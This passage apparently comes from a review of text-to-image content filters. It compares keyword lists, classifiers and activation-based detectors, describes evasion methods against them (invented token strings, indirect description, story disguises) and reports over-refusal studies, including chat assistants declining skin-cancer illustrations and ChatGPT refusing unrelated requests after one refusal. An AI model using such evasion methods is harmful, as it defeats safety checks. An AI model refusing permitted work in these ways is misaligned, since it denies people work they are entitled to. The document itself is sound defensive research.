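| Explicit pornography | 97.6% | 2.1% | 1.3% |
| Weapons and conflict | 84.6% | 22.2% | 11.0% |

The list did better in ten categories, the classifier in three, and they tied in one. Much of the list's lead comes from logos and cartoon characters, which can be listed by name and which the classifier wasn't designed to detect. Without those two categories, the averages are 13.4% for the list and 18.7% for the classifier. The classifier did better on weapons, presumably because a prompt can describe a fight in many ways without using any of the 20 listed terms.

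But the list had a large advantage, because Zhang and colleagues built it from the same prompts they tested it on. They used GPT-4o, OpenAI's general-purpose model at the time, to extract keywords from every risky prompt. For most categories they kept the 20 most frequent keywords, but for logos, cartoon characters and political figures they listed every name that appeared. An operator could not compile such a list, because it would require knowing users' prompts in advance.

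The prompts were also unusually easy for a keyword list to catch. GPT-4o had polished most of them under instructions to emphasise the name of the risk category, so "political metaphor" and "political sensitivity" are among the most common keywords, though hardly any user would type either phrase when asking for a picture. In the blood and drugs categories, a single keyword was enough to find about 90% of the prompts.

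The experiment included no harmless prompts, so a filter that refused every request would have had a perfect score of zero. The list's false-positive rate is unknown, but it may well be high, because the list contains "dark", "bag", "store" and "power". A service that used it would refuse a request for a picture of a paper bag.

The two studies therefore disagree much less than they appear to from their headline numbers. CoPro's explicit prompts contain the listed words by design, and the word list did well on those too, outperforming every other filter on the unseen concepts and coming second to Latent Guard on the training concepts. The synonym test shows how the list performs when prompts use other words, and Zhang and colleagues ran no equivalent test in their main comparison. A fairer comparison would take the keywords from half of the prompts, test the list on the other half, and add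 harmless prompts on similar subjects.

Even the 11.9% is uncertain. Elsewhere in the paper, the team reports that the list detected 92.9% of the prompts, including 99.8% of those about political figures. If the list blocked 99.8% of the political prompts, at most 0.2% could have produced a picture, but the main comparison gives 17.8%. The team may have used two versions of the list, or matched words differently in the two experiments.

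### Altered words and indirect description

Zhang and colleagues also tried to evade the filters. They took 700 of their prompts, 50 from each category, and rewrote them with five automated methods from earlier research. Two methods swap forbidden words for invented strings that have a similar effect on the generator. Another describes the forbidden subject through metaphor. The table gives the share of prompts that produced a risky picture.

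| Method | Keyword list | Text classifier | Four filters combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| No rewriting | 2% | 19% | 0% |
| Invented strings, first method | 64% | 23% | 5% |
| Invented strings, second method | 17% | 40% | 9% |
| Indirect description | 41% | 52% | 25% |

The results of the first method fit the usual account of the two kinds of filter, in which a list cannot match a string that nobody has seen before but a classifier can still respond to the rest of the prompt. The paper concludes that invented strings defeat keyword filters in general, but the second method got more prompts past the classifier than past the list, so the way the strings are chosen evidently matters.

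Indirect description had the highest success rate against the classifier and against all four filters together. Compared with the original prompts, it raised the list's failure rate by 39 percentage points and the classifier's by 33, so this experiment is not evidence that lists resist it better. The other two methods, which also use a language model to reword the request, got 10% and 22% of prompts past the list and 27% past the classifier.

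El Khader and colleagues tested DiffGuard, their small trained classifier, on prompts from the first invented-string method. Nine of ten versions missed less than 3% of them, and the tenth missed 10%. This agrees with the classifier column of the table, but the same reservation applies as for the LLM on CoPro, because the harmless prompts were tidy sentences written by another language model and DiffGuard needed only to tell tidy text from garbled text.

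Qi, Tang and colleagues (2025) report in *SafeGuider* that a filter which, like Latent Guard, works on the encoder's output resisted attacks better. A small network takes as its input the vector for the prompt's end marker, because it gathers information from all the other words. On kinds of attack absent from the training data, at most 5.5% of prompts with substituted words and at most 1.1% of those with inserted symbols succeeded. Success rates against commercial moderation services ranged from 2% to 99%.

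Qi and colleagues also report that every harmless prompt still produced a picture. This is not evidence of a zero false-positive rate, because SafeGuider edits unsafe prompts instead of refusing them. It changes any prompt it classifies as unsafe until the prompt is classified as safe, then generates a picture from the edited version. If it misclassified a harmless prompt, the user would get a picture of something slightly different.

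### Prompts that people wrote to look innocent

The best evidence on indirect description comes from prompts written by people. *Adversarial Nibbler* (Quaye, Parrish and colleagues, 2024) describes a public competition held in 2023 to find prompts that look safe but produce unsafe pictures. Participants typed a prompt, saw up to 12 pictures from five generators, and submitted any harmful picture with its prompt. In total, 88 people submitted 1,518 pairs. Five professional raters then judged each prompt and each picture.

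The team compared the raters' judgments of the prompts with the outputs of five proprietary text classifiers. It counted a prompt as flagged if any of the five gave it a high probability of harm. The results were poor.

| Raters' verdict on the prompt | Flagged by the classifiers | Passed by the classifiers |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe | 227 | 504 |
| Safe | 132 | 657 |

The classifiers flagged 227 of the 731 prompts that the raters considered unsafe (31% recall) and 132 of the 789 that the raters considered safe (a 17% false-positive rate). An unsafe prompt was thus less than twice as likely to be flagged as a safe one. Of the 504 unsafe prompts that got through, 87% had produced a picture that the raters also judged unsafe. Quaye and colleagues attribute the gap between the raters and the classifiers to context, since human readers notice hints that the classifiers often failed to detect.

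The results look even worse when a request is judged by its picture instead of its wording. Raters found the picture unsafe for 64% of the prompts that both they and the classifiers had passed. Combining the corresponding percentages for all four groups of prompts (passed or flagged by the raters, and passed or flagged by the classifiers) gives about 1,073 unsafe pictures. The classifiers would have stopped about 20% of these, and would also have refused about 32% of the requests that led to safe pictures.

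By the same calculation, about 44% of the unsafe pictures came from prompts that the raters considered safe. A text filter that agreed perfectly with the raters would have let all of those prompts through. Participants in the competition searched for such cases and submitted only their successes, so this share doesn't estimate how often a safe-looking prompt produces an unsafe picture in ordinary use.

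Image classifiers did far better on the same submissions, catching about 86% of the pictures that the raters considered unsafe. Zhang and colleagues found that text filters worked better. When they used each of their two image classifiers alone, 66% and 51% of prompts still produced a risky picture, far more than with either text filter. The results differ at least partly because Zhang's prompts described the forbidden content plainly, while the competitors kept it out of the text but still got it into the picture. The two teams also used different image classifiers, and one of Zhang's detected little besides pornography.

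### Summarising a prompt before judging it

Users can also hide a request by having a language model surround it with a long, harmless story. *Finding a Wolf in Sheep's Clothing* (Cooper, Narnoli and Surdeanu, 2024) tests a simple defence in which one model summarises the prompt in a sentence, which should remove the padding, and another judges the summary.

The experiment used 940 prompts, 235 of them for testing. All the inappropriate prompts were disguised, as were nearly half of the appropriate ones. GPT-4o had a recall of 0.96 and a precision of 0.33 without summaries. When it judged its own summaries of the prompts, recall fell to 0.79 and precision rose to 0.83. A small trained classifier's recall rose from 0.92 to 1.00 when it used summaries written by a model smaller than GPT-4o, and its precision stayed at 0.96.

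Cooper and colleagues report these gains as improvements in the F1 score, which combines precision and recall in one number:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

With summaries, GPT-4o's score rose from 0.49 to 0.81, and the small classifier's rose from 0.94 to 0.98. The published scores are consistent with a test set containing only about 24 inappropriate prompts. If so, the small classifier caught 22 of them without summaries and all 24 with them, so its improvement is based on two prompts.

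The change in GPT-4o's behaviour is more convincing, though mainly because it made fewer wrong refusals. Judging by the scores, it wrongly flagged about 47 of 211 appropriate prompts before summarising and about 4 after. It also missed four more inappropriate prompts after summarising. A summary can evidently remove a suspicious-sounding story from a harmless request, but sometimes it also removes the forbidden part of an inappropriate one.

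The small classifier had an advantage because the team had trained it on prompts with the same kind of disguise, while GPT-4o saw only two examples. The study therefore can't establish that small trained classifiers are generally better at this, or that summarising would help against other disguises. Cooper and colleagues acknowledge that they focused on one type of attack.

### False positives from the same classifiers

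Kim and colleagues tested some of what the keyword-list study left out. They took 2,216 of the risky prompts that Zhang and colleagues had collected, added 2,400 harmless ones adapted from captions of ordinary photographs, and ran three text filters on both sets. One of the filters was the trained classifier that had performed worse than the keyword list.

On prompts in standard American English, that classifier caught 72% of the risky ones and refused 16% of the harmless ones. The corresponding figures were 37% and 3.8% for Latent Guard, and 30% and 0.2% for OpenAI's Moderation API. The experiment didn't include a word list, so the false-positive rate of one on these prompts is still unknown.

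The 72% figure supports the correction to the classifier's published average. If the share of prompts producing a risky picture fell from 79.0% to 24.7%, the classifier stopped about 69% of the prompts that would otherwise have produced one. If the share fell to 17.0%, the classifier stopped about 78% of them. The comparison is rough because the two teams used different mixtures of categories.

Latent Guard had a recall of 37% in Kim and colleagues' test, compared with at least 73% on CoPro, a figure implied by its accuracy of 0.867 on explicit prompts with unseen concepts. For the CoPro test, its developers chose the threshold using prompts from the same source as the test prompts, and they listed the concepts that the test prompts contained. Kim and colleagues' risky prompts include logos and cartoon characters, which a list of harmful concepts probably doesn't cover.

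Rewriting the prompts in African American Vernacular English raised Latent Guard's recall from 37% to 52% and its false-positive rate from 3.8% to 8.1%. Lowering the filter's threshold would have a similar effect, but this change would affect only people who write in the dialect. Kim and colleagues also tested standard English prompts with enough random typing errors to change the encoder's output by the same amount as the dialect did. The errors did not have the same effect, so the filters were responding to something more specific than unfamiliar text.

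El Khader and colleagues tested ten versions of DiffGuard on 1,433 prompts. The false-positive rate, the share of harmless prompts refused, ranged from 4.5% to 29.7%, depending on model size and on whether the team had first removed capitals, numbers and punctuation from the prompts. This cleaning cut the smallest model's rate from 29.7% to 10.1%. On a second set of 600 prompts, it cut that model's rate from 45.4% to 2.2%, but raised the share of unsafe prompts the model missed from 2.1% to 7.0%.

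According to the paper's summary, its prompt filter has 8% higher precision and 14% higher recall than four existing filters. These are relative gains over the best existing filter on each measure. Precision was 0.94, compared with 0.87, and recall was 0.95, compared with 0.83, so the differences were 7 and 12 percentage points. All four existing filters check finished images instead of prompts, and the team took their scores from an earlier paper. The comparison therefore provides no evidence about word lists.

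The headline scores are also slightly higher than those in the paper's breakdown for the same collection. They correspond to an F1 of 0.94, but none of the ten versions exceeds 0.92 in the breakdown.

### Reading the generator's early computation

Li and colleagues compared prompt filters with detectors that run after the generator has started work. Their own detector, from October 2026, relies on classifier-free guidance, a technique many generators use. At each step, the generator processes the unfinished picture twice, once with the user's prompt and once without it. The difference between the two results indicates what the prompt is adding, and the generator uses that difference to steer the picture.

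The detector reads the same difference from one layer inside the generator. If *H*<sub>*t*</sub><sup>prompt</sup> is the layer's activity at step *t* with the prompt and *H*<sub>*t*</sub><sup>none</sup> its activity without it, then

*D*<sub>*t*</sub> = *H*<sub>*t*</sub><sup>prompt</sup> − *H*<sub>*t*</sub><sup>none</sup>

*D*<sub>*t*</sub> has many channels, each with a value at every position in the picture. For each channel, the detector calculates the mean of those values, which keeps their direction, and the root mean square, which measures their size. It joins the results from steps 5, 10 and 15, compresses them to 128 numbers, and uses a weighted sum of those numbers as the risk score. The detector adds little computation because the generator computes both versions anyway.

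For each generator, the team fitted one detector for nudity and another for violence. Each detector needed only 144 examples of the forbidden concept and 256 harmless ones, with no examples of attacks. The test covered five generators and eight collections of unsafe prompts, many of them designed to evade safeguards. The team set the threshold for every method so that the method refused 5% of the same 300 harmless prompts.

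| Method | What it reads | Average recall, by generator |
|---|---|---|
| Text classifier | Prompt | 25% |
| Latent Guard | Encoder's output | 40–43% |
| GuardT2I | Encoder's output, turned back into words | 40–42% |
| DAG | Generator's activity | 43–60% |
| Wukong | Generator's activity | 76–87% |
| IGD | Generator's activity | 76–91% |
| New detector | Generator's activity | 92–96% |

The new detector had the highest recall in 37 of the 40 combinations of generator and collection. Its lowest recall was 78%, on a set of altered-word prompts for Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium. The prompt filters' recall varied much more with the subject of the prompt. On Stable Diffusion 1.4, GuardT2I caught 85% of nudity prompts from one attack method but only 25% of violence prompts from the same method.

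The text classifier is the same public model that Kim and colleagues tested. It caught 72% of risky prompts in their test and an average of 25% in this one, where the threshold was stricter and the prompts were harder. The published results don't show how much each change contributed to the drop. Latent Guard performed more consistently. Two teams using different prompts measured its recall at about 40%, with false-positive rates of 4% to 5%. Those figures are probably a better guide to its performance than the results on CoPro.

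The filters did worse on harmless prompts about sensitive subjects. Of the 1,600 harmless prompts that resemble forbidden ones, Latent Guard wrongly flagged 14% to 16% and GuardT2I 26% to 33%, depending on the generator. DAG wrongly flagged about 8% on both generators, close to the new detector's 5% and 8%.

These results strongly support checking more than the text, at least for nudity and violence. Li's team did not test subjects such as logos, politicians or fraud, and each further subject would need its own detector. If a service ran 14 detectors that each wrongly and independently refused 5% of harmless requests, it would refuse 1 − 0.95<sup>14</sup>, or about 51%, of harmless requests. The errors would probably overlap, so the real figure would be lower, but the service would still have to tighten every threshold and accept lower recall. The attack prompts also came from earlier research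 and were not designed to evade this detector.

### What the results would mean in live traffic

The table applies the precision formula to the studies that report both error rates or give enough information to calculate or bound them. It assumes that 1% of requests are violating. The rows use different prompts, so they can't be used to rank the filters.

| Filter and test prompts | Recall | False-positive rate | Precision at a 1% base rate |
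|---|---|---|---|
| Word list, explicit CoPro prompts | 79–100% before allowing for the lower limit on errors; 83–100% after | 4–21% | 5–19% |
| Word list, CoPro synonyms | 0–17% | 4–21% | Under 1% |
| Public text classifier, risky prompts and photo captions | 72% | 16% | 4% |
| Latent Guard, same prompts | 37% | 3.8% | 9% |
| OpenAI's Moderation API, same prompts | 30% | 0.2% | 59% |
| DiffGuard, version with fewest false positives | 94% | 4.5% | 17% |
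| Five text classifiers combined, competition prompts | 31% | 17% | 2% |
| GPT-4o, prompts disguised by a story | 96% | 22% | 4% |
| GPT-4o after summarising, same prompts | 79% | 1.9% | 30% |

Kim and colleagues ran three filters on the same prompts, and the filters' ranking depends on the measure. On a set split evenly between risky and safe prompts, the public classifier would be 78% accurate, Latent Guard 67% and the Moderation API 65%. If 1% of prompts were risky, ranking the filters by precision would reverse that order. An operator who wanted mainly to avoid wrong refusals would choose the Moderation API, though it would miss 70% of the risky prompts.

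The 59% precision is a loose estimate. A false-positive rate of 0.2% on 2,400 captions means the API wrongly flagged five. With so few errors, the 95% confidence interval for the rate runs from about 0.07% to 0.49%, and the corresponding precision falls from 82% to 38%.

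## Tests of harmless requests that get refused

Kim and colleagues used captions of everyday photographs as their harmless prompts, which are an easy test for a filter. A filter is far more likely to block someone designing a crime scene for a video game. To measure over-refusal, researchers therefore write harmless prompts on sensitive subjects and count how many an image service refuses.

### How OVERT was built

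*OVERT* (Cheng, Huang and colleagues, 2025) is the first large collection of this kind. It has 4,600 harmless prompts in nine categories: individuals' privacy, organisations' information, copyright, discrimination, self-harm, sexual content, illegal activities, unethical or unsafe actions, and violence.

For seven of the categories, the team started with harmless questions that chatbots tend to refuse. Gemini 2.0 Flash, a Google language model, turned the questions into requests for pictures. It turned a question about what drug trafficking is into several requests, including one for a video-game scene in which the player plans smuggling routes. The chatbot questions about violence and discrimination were too mild, so Gemini wrote new prompts for those categories. One asks for a stage production of *Macbeth* with a bloody dagger.

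Gemini then labelled each prompt as harmful or harmless, and the team discarded the harmful ones. Since the same model had written and judged the prompts, two of the researchers checked 100 per category by hand. They agreed with 92.6% to 100% of Gemini's "harmless" labels, depending on the category.

Many of the remaining prompts were so innocent that hardly any filter would refuse them. The team therefore submitted each one eight times to Chameleon-7B, an open model from Meta that handles text and images, and kept only those it refused often enough. The threshold was one refusal in eight for five categories, but eight in eight for illegal activities. Because OVERT consists of prompts that another cautious model had already refused, refusal rates on it are bound to be much higher than for ordinary requests. The different thresholds also make comparisons between categories unreliable.

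For the harmful set, Gemini altered a sample of 1,800 harmless prompts as little as possible to make them harmful. Filtering left 1,785. The researchers checked 200 of these and judged 4.5% to be harmless. The set contains plainly harmful requests, with no deliberate attempts at evasion.

### Results for five products

Cheng and colleagues tested five image products, most of which newer models have since replaced. They used 200 harmless prompts per category, or 100 for the web version of DALL-E 3, which they tested by hand. They counted error messages, replies declining the request and blacked-out pictures as refusals. They counted a response to a harmful prompt as safe if it was a refusal or a picture that at least two of three AI judges rated harmless.

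| Product | Harmless prompts refused | Harmful prompts refused | Safe responses to harmful prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| DALL-E 3 on the web | 51.7% | 76.3% | 82.5% |
| FLUX1.1-Pro | 35.9% | 54.6% | 62.2% |
| Imagen 3 | 29.1% | 48.6% | 57.5% |
| DALL-E 3 API | 18.5% | 57.2% | 67.4% |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 | 2.0% | 3.0% | 19.5% |

DALL-E 3 refused almost three times as many harmless prompts through ChatGPT's website as through the API, the interface for developers. Cheng and colleagues suspect that OpenAI used the same filters with stricter settings for the general public. The chat model may also have refused some requests itself.

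The researchers' settings also affected the results. They set FLUX's safety tolerance to its lowest level, presumably the strictest, and told DALL-E 3 to use each prompt as written, although it normally rewrites prompts first.

The results in the last column depend heavily on the AI judges having seen the prompt as well as the picture. For example, a picture of people leaning over a table of blueprints suggests arson only to a judge that has read the prompt. When the researchers withheld the prompt, the share of responses judged safe rose from 19.5% to 70.7% for Stable Diffusion and from 57.5% to 83.7% for Imagen.

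The label "harmless" is also open to dispute. Cheng and colleagues applied one policy to all five products, so some of the refusals may have been correct under a company's own rules. The label is weakest for copyright. On four of the five products, between 16.5% and 24.5% of the supposedly harmless prompts produced pictures in which the judges found a copyright problem.

### Whether safety costs harmless requests

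Cheng and colleagues report a rank correlation of 0.898 between refusals of harmless prompts and safe responses to harmful ones, and they describe the trade-off as fundamental. A rank correlation compares two orderings of the same items. It is 1 if the orderings match and −1 if one is the reverse of the other:

ρ = 1 − 6Σ*d*² / (*n*(*n*² − 1))

Here *n* is the number of items and *d* is the difference between an item's two ranks. For the five averages in the table, the differences are 0, 1, 1, 2 and 0, so ρ = 1 − 36/120 = 0.7. This is weak evidence because, with only five products, 14 of the 120 possible orderings would give a correlation at least as high. Without Stable Diffusion, which refuses almost nothing, the correlation falls to 0.4.

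The published figure probably comes from a chart with 20 points, which shows each product's results in four broad groups of categories. Averaging the categories within each group and correlating the 20 results gives 0.91. But the 20 results come from only five products. FLUX, for example, refused few prompts about privacy and many about violence, whether they were harmful or not. Such differences raise the correlation, but they only mean that a product refuses more prompts on the subjects it filters.

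The DALL-E 3 API had better averages than FLUX on both measures, which suggests that a better filter can avoid the trade-off. However, the two products filter different things, which the averages don't show.

| Categories | Product | Harmless prompts refused | Safe responses to harmful prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Privacy and copyright (3) | DALL-E 3 API | 11.7% | 61.8% |
| | FLUX1.1-Pro | 6.8% | 15.5% |
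| The other six | DALL-E 3 API | 21.9% | 70.2% |
| | FLUX1.1-Pro | 50.5% | 85.5% |

In both groups, the product with more safe responses also refused more harmless prompts. The API does better overall because FLUX did so little about privacy and copyright.

Results within single categories give better evidence that filters differ in quality. On sexual content, the DALL-E 3 API, Imagen 3 and FLUX all responded safely to at least 99.5% of harmful prompts, but the API refused 34% of harmless ones, compared with 68% for Imagen and 62% for FLUX. On self-harm, the API did better than Imagen on both measures. It responded safely to 77% of harmful prompts and refused 9% of harmless ones, compared with 58% and 18% for Imagen.

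A service can therefore reduce wrong refusals without giving up much safety by switching to a better filter. If the two versions of DALL-E 3 did share their filters, they show how making an existing filter stricter instead can increase wrong refusals. The web version had 15 percentage points more safe responses than the API, but also 33 points more wrong refusals.

### More refusals of harmless prompts than harmful ones

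Two products refused a larger share of the harmless prompts about illegal activities than of the harmful ones. DALL-E 3 on the web refused 74.0% of the harmless prompts and 67.0% of the harmful ones, while FLUX refused 72.5% and 58.4%. In one pair of prompts, a request for a smuggling scene in a video game was refused, but a request for a realistic version of the scene was accepted. Cheng and colleagues conclude that the refusal mechanisms may have critical flaws.

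The difference for DALL-E 3 is seven prompts in a hundred, which could be chance. The difference for FLUX is too large to be chance, but the way the team built the two sets probably contributed to it. The team included a harmless prompt about illegal activities only if Chameleon refused it eight times out of eight, the highest threshold for any category, and applied no such test to the harmful prompts. The team also told Gemini to make the harmless prompts likely to set off a filter, but didn't do so for the harmful ones. Selection can't be the whole explanation, however, because unethical or unsafe actions had the next-highest threshold, 0.75, and every closed product refused more harmful than harmless prompts in that category.

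The type of filter may also matter. According to Cheng and colleagues, FLUX relies on an output check. Such a check might block a lurid game scene but allow a picture of people studying a map, whatever the prompt said they were planning.

### Rewriting the prompts

Cheng and colleagues also tested whether rewording a harmless prompt would prevent a wrong refusal. Gemini rewrote prompts from two categories, either by adding an innocent context, such as education, or by replacing sensitive words with neutral ones. The researchers then judged by hand whether each new prompt kept the original meaning. The table gives refusal rates before and after rewriting.

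| Category | Meaning kept | Imagen 3 | DALL-E 3 on the web | FLUX1.1-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual content | 66.2% | 68.0% → 50.5% | 36.5% → 7.0% | 62.0% → 41.9% |
| Illegal activities | 44.0% | 48.0% → 2.0% | 74.0% → 3.0% | 72.5% → 46.0% |

Refusals fell in all six cases, but rewriting helps users only when the prompt keeps its meaning and also produces a picture. For illegal activities, only 44.0% of rewritten prompts kept their meaning, so at most 44.0% did both. Imagen had accepted 52% of the original prompts, so rewriting left its users worse off. DALL-E 3 on the web, the strictest product, had accepted only 26%. It refused 3.0% after rewriting, so at least 44.0% − 3.0% = 41% of prompts kept their meaning and produced a picture, if the two rates describe the same prompts. Rewriting therefore helped its users.

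The experiment covered only harmless prompts. A service would also need to know how many harmful prompts get through after the same treatment.

### Which filter was responsible

OVERT measures whole products, most of which are closed. The exception is Stable Diffusion 3.5, to which the researchers added an output check themselves. FLUX's black pictures suggest that it also has an output check. DALL-E 3 and Imagen 3 filter both text and pictures, and an outsider usually can't tell which filter caused a refusal. Cheng and colleagues credit the DALL-E 3 API's relatively good results to a text filter based on a language model. That is plausible, but they couldn't switch the filter off or replace it with a word list, so their results don't establish which kind of filter refuses fewer harmless requests.

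In an earlier audit, *Exploring the Boundaries of Content Moderation in Text-to-Image Generation*, Riccio, Curto and Oliver (2024) submitted 161 prompts to five image generators: three from Stability AI, plus Midjourney and Microsoft's version of DALL-E 3. All five blocked every prompt containing "nude" or a related word, including one for visitors looking at a nude sculpture in a museum. But Midjourney and the Stability models often drew nudes when a prompt named a famous painting or statue without using the word, which strongly suggests that keywords triggered the refusals. At the time, Midjourney and OpenAI banned even non-explicit nudity. Stability AI's rules mentioned only explicit content, so refusing the museum prompt went beyond its own rules.

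### Tests of newer products

Tests from 2026 show low refusal rates on everyday subjects. *T2LSC-Bench* (2026), which tests how well generators control details of a picture, gave 1,200 prompts to each of six models. Filters blocked 24 prompts for GPT-image-1.5, 16 for Qwen-Image-2.0 and none for the other four models. All 40 blocked prompts involved a Disney storefront.

*Prompt Revision as a Source of Cultural Bias in Text-to-Image Systems* (Urman, Lichtenegger and colleagues, 2026) tested image generators with 8,960 prompts about daily life, politics, religion and other subjects in 15 languages. GPT-image-1.5 blocked 105 of them (1.2%) and Imagen 4 blocked none. DALL-E 3, which the team had tested a year earlier, blocked 152 (1.7%). The team retried each refused prompt up to five times and counted only repeated failures, so a user who gives up after one refusal would see a higher rate.

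Wrong refusals are more common near sensitive subjects. Yang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Text-Aware, Vision-Blind*, tested requests to edit uploaded pictures. The harmless requests were for edits such as improving the brightness or blurring anything sensitive. Some pictures were harmless but came from collections on risky themes such as violence, while others were neutral photographs.

| Harmless edits refused | Gemini 2.5 Flash Image | GPT-image-1-mini |
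|---|---|---|
| Neutral photographs | 3.6% | 0.7% |
| Harmless pictures on risky themes | 10.9% | 7.0% |
| Unsafe pictures, edits to reduce the risk | 20.2% | 20.5% |

The published averages for pictures on risky themes, 14.0% and 11.5%, also include edits to unsafe pictures. The middle row leaves those edits out, so its figures can be compared more fairly with those for neutral photographs.

The two products refused about one in five requests to blur the disturbing part of a picture (bottom row), although the edit would have made the picture safer. They refused 87.1% and 81.6% of edits with a harmful purpose. But the refusal rate was almost the same whether the uploaded picture was safe or unsafe, so refusals seem to have depended on the wording of the request. GPT-image-1-mini refused every request that used one harmful instruction but only 67% of those that used another, although OpenAI's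 Moderation API had given both instructions the same score. Yang and colleagues suspect that particular words trigger the refusals.

All these tests submit each prompt on its own, so they can't detect a refusal that depends on the earlier conversation. *The Violation State* (DeVilling, 2026) reports such refusals by ChatGPT in November 2025. In 30 conversations, DeVilling uploaded a watermarked photograph of a room and asked ChatGPT to remove the text. It refused, and also refused his next request, for a new picture of the room. He then requested four unrelated pictures: a kitchen, a bedroom, an abstract pattern and a coffee cup. ChatGPT refused 116 of these 120 requests. In ten conversations that began with the four harmless requests instead, it refused none of the 40.

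The effect is far too large to be chance, but the experiment doesn't isolate its cause. The ten comparison conversations had no uploaded photograph, so the upload itself might have contributed. DeVilling also tested only one website, on one day. If other services behave the same way, one wrong refusal could lead to several more, and a false-positive rate measured on separate prompts would understate how often users are wrongly refused.

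### Whose requests get refused

Several studies have found wrong refusals concentrated on particular groups and subjects. The highest recent rates are for prompts about race and religion. For *IMPLICIT-Bench*, Dai, Liu and colleagues (2026) wrote 1,831 neutral prompts to test generators for stereotypes and submitted each one three times. Google's Nano Banana 2 returned no picture for 21.2% of the requests. The rate was 44.0% for requests about race, 29.9% for religion and 19.0% for professions. GPT Image 2 failed to return a picture for only 0.3% of requests.

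Some of the missing pictures may not be policy refusals. One of the prompts asks for Persian people "described in terms of their social and cultural outlook", which is hard to draw. On Google's website, the model sometimes returned text for such prompts. Still, GPT Image 2 produced pictures for nearly all of the prompts, so they weren't impossible to draw.

The evidence on sexual and gender minorities is thinner. *Stereotypes and Smut* (2023) reports that DALL-E 2 refused several prompts for a smiling person stroking a dog when the person was described as "trans", "transgender" or "cisgender", but does not give a refusal rate. Since "cisgender" also led to refusals, the filter may have reacted to gender vocabulary in general. A year later, Riccio and colleagues tested five generators, and none blocked a portrait of a person undergoing gender transition.

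The same audit found many refusals of prompts about health and women's bodies. Each of the six health prompts was restricted by at least one generator, and four of the five generators blocked a prompt for a breastfeeding baby. Four also refused to draw a pole dancer, while none refused to draw a mafia boss or an assassin. Riccio and colleagues tried each prompt only once per generator and counted it as restricted if the service delivered fewer pictures than usual. Their audit is therefore better for identifying sensitive subjects than for measuring how often users are refused.

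Medical illustrators can run into outright bans. *Demographic inaccuracies and biases in the depiction of patients* tested four generators on requests for pictures of patients with 29 diseases. Adobe Firefly produced none for HIV infection or liver cirrhosis because of company rules, while the other three covered every disease. *Introducing Artificial Intelligence into Surgical Practice for Cancer Care* describes requests made to four chat assistants in August 2026 for illustrations of three skin cancers. ChatGPT and Gemini supplied them, but Claude and Copilot declined, citing the danger of misleading the public or encouraging self-diagnosis. Three prompts are too few to estimate a refusal rate, but a surgeon using Claude or Copilot to prepare a leaflet would have had to switch assistants.

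Urman and colleagues found a similar problem with political subjects in some countries. DALL-E 3 and GPT-image-1.5 disproportionately blocked political prompts set in non-Western or authoritarian countries. Of the 8,960 prompts, 640 were political. If every blocked prompt had been political, GPT-image-1.5 would have blocked 16% of the political prompts and DALL-E 3 24%, so these figures are upper limits. An overall rate below 2% can therefore include a much higher rate for people who want pictures of political life in their own country.

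## What operators report about the filters in their own products

An outside tester usually sees only whether a picture comes back. The company running the service can also record each filter's decision on the same request and let the generator finish a picture that a filter would have stopped. OpenAI has published its own test results for the versions of its image service released in March 2025, April 2026 and September 2026. The tests changed between releases, so the results can't be read as a trend, and only the 2025 tests measured wrong refusals.

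### Two scores, with and without the chat model

When OpenAI added image generation to GPT-4o, it graded the safeguards with two scores. The safety score, which OpenAI calls "not_unsafe", measures how often the system avoided producing a picture that broke the policy. The acceptance score, "not_overrefuse", measures how often it accepted a request that the policy allowed. A perfect system would score 1 on both.

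OpenAI calculated the scores for two arrangements. In one, only the prompt filter and the output check could stop an image. In the other, the chat model could also refuse to start the image tool.

OpenAI tested both arrangements on three sets of requests. For the red-team set, it asked outside testers to attack the system, with jailbreaks allowed, and turned thousands of their conversations into an automated test. The synthetic set consisted of thousands of machine-written conversations that covered each part of the policy, some with uploaded pictures. The realistic set contained text prompts meant to resemble users' actual requests.

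| Test set | Safety, filters only | Safety, with chat model | Acceptance, filters only | Acceptance, with chat model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red-team | 0.955 | 0.971 | 0.941 | 0.856 |
| Synthetic | 0.969 | 0.975 | 0.899 | 0.830 |
| Realistic | 0.929 | 0.932 | 0.996 | 0.993 |

On the red-team set, the chat model's refusals cut unsafe results from 4.5% to 2.9% but raised wrong refusals from 5.9% to 14.4%. On the realistic set, they changed each score by only 0.3 percentage points.

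The mix of prompts probably explains most of the difference. Red-teamers test the limits of a policy, so even their permitted requests tend to resemble forbidden ones, and a cautious chat model refuses many of them. Most realistic prompts are far from those limits. The red-team conversations may also have given the chat model more signs of bad intent, which would explain why it removed over a third of the remaining unsafe results on the red-team set but only about 4% on the realistic set.

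The chat model's caution leads to more wrongful refusals for each unsafe picture prevented if a service's traffic resembles the red-team set rather than the realistic one. Suppose the safety score covers only violating requests, the acceptance score covers only harmless ones, and 1% of a million requests are violating. At the realistic rates, the chat model would prevent about 30 unsafe pictures and wrongly refuse about 3,000 more harmless requests, or 100 for each picture prevented. At the red-team rates, it would prevent 160 unsafe pictures and wrongly refuse about 84,000 more harmless requests, or more than 500 for each picture prevented.

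The safety score is lowest on the realistic set, which is odd. If 7% of ordinary requests produced forbidden pictures, the service would have been in serious trouble. OpenAI drew the prompts from its safety categories, so the set probably contains a higher share of violating requests than live traffic, or else the score covers only the violating ones. OpenAI doesn't report the set's size or what share of its prompts were violating. The set also leaves out uploaded pictures, so it provides no evidence about edits.

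These scores show the effect of adding a language model's judgment to filters already running. They don't separate the prompt filter's effect from the output check's, because OpenAI switched the two on and off together.

### Where the extra refusals fell

OpenAI also reported results for three subjects. In the table below, the result before each arrow is for the filters alone, and the result after it is for the filters plus the chat model.

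| Subject | Test set | Examples | Unsafe results | Wrong refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Violent, abusive or hateful pictures | Red-team | 1,266 | 8.6% → 4.8% | 8.3% → 20.5% |
| | Synthetic | 1,627 | 4.1% → 3.2% | 11.1% → 17.9% |
| Erotic pictures | Red-team | 364 | 2.9% → 2.1% | 8.8% → 11.6% |
| | Synthetic | 927 | 1.0% → 0.8% | 12.5% → 14.1% |
| Instructions for illicit activities | Red-team | 25 | 0.1% → 0.1% | 4.1% → 4.1% |
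| | Synthetic | 309 | 2.8% → 2.3% | 2.6% → 5.2% |

The chat model had by far its largest effect on violence, abuse and hate, where it nearly halved the unsafe results on the red-team set but more than doubled the wrong refusals. OpenAI's policy on these subjects depended heavily on context. It generally allowed violence in art and fiction but not photorealistic gore in certain contexts, and it allowed hateful symbols in critical or educational pictures but not in propaganda. OpenAI said these boundaries were hard to draw.

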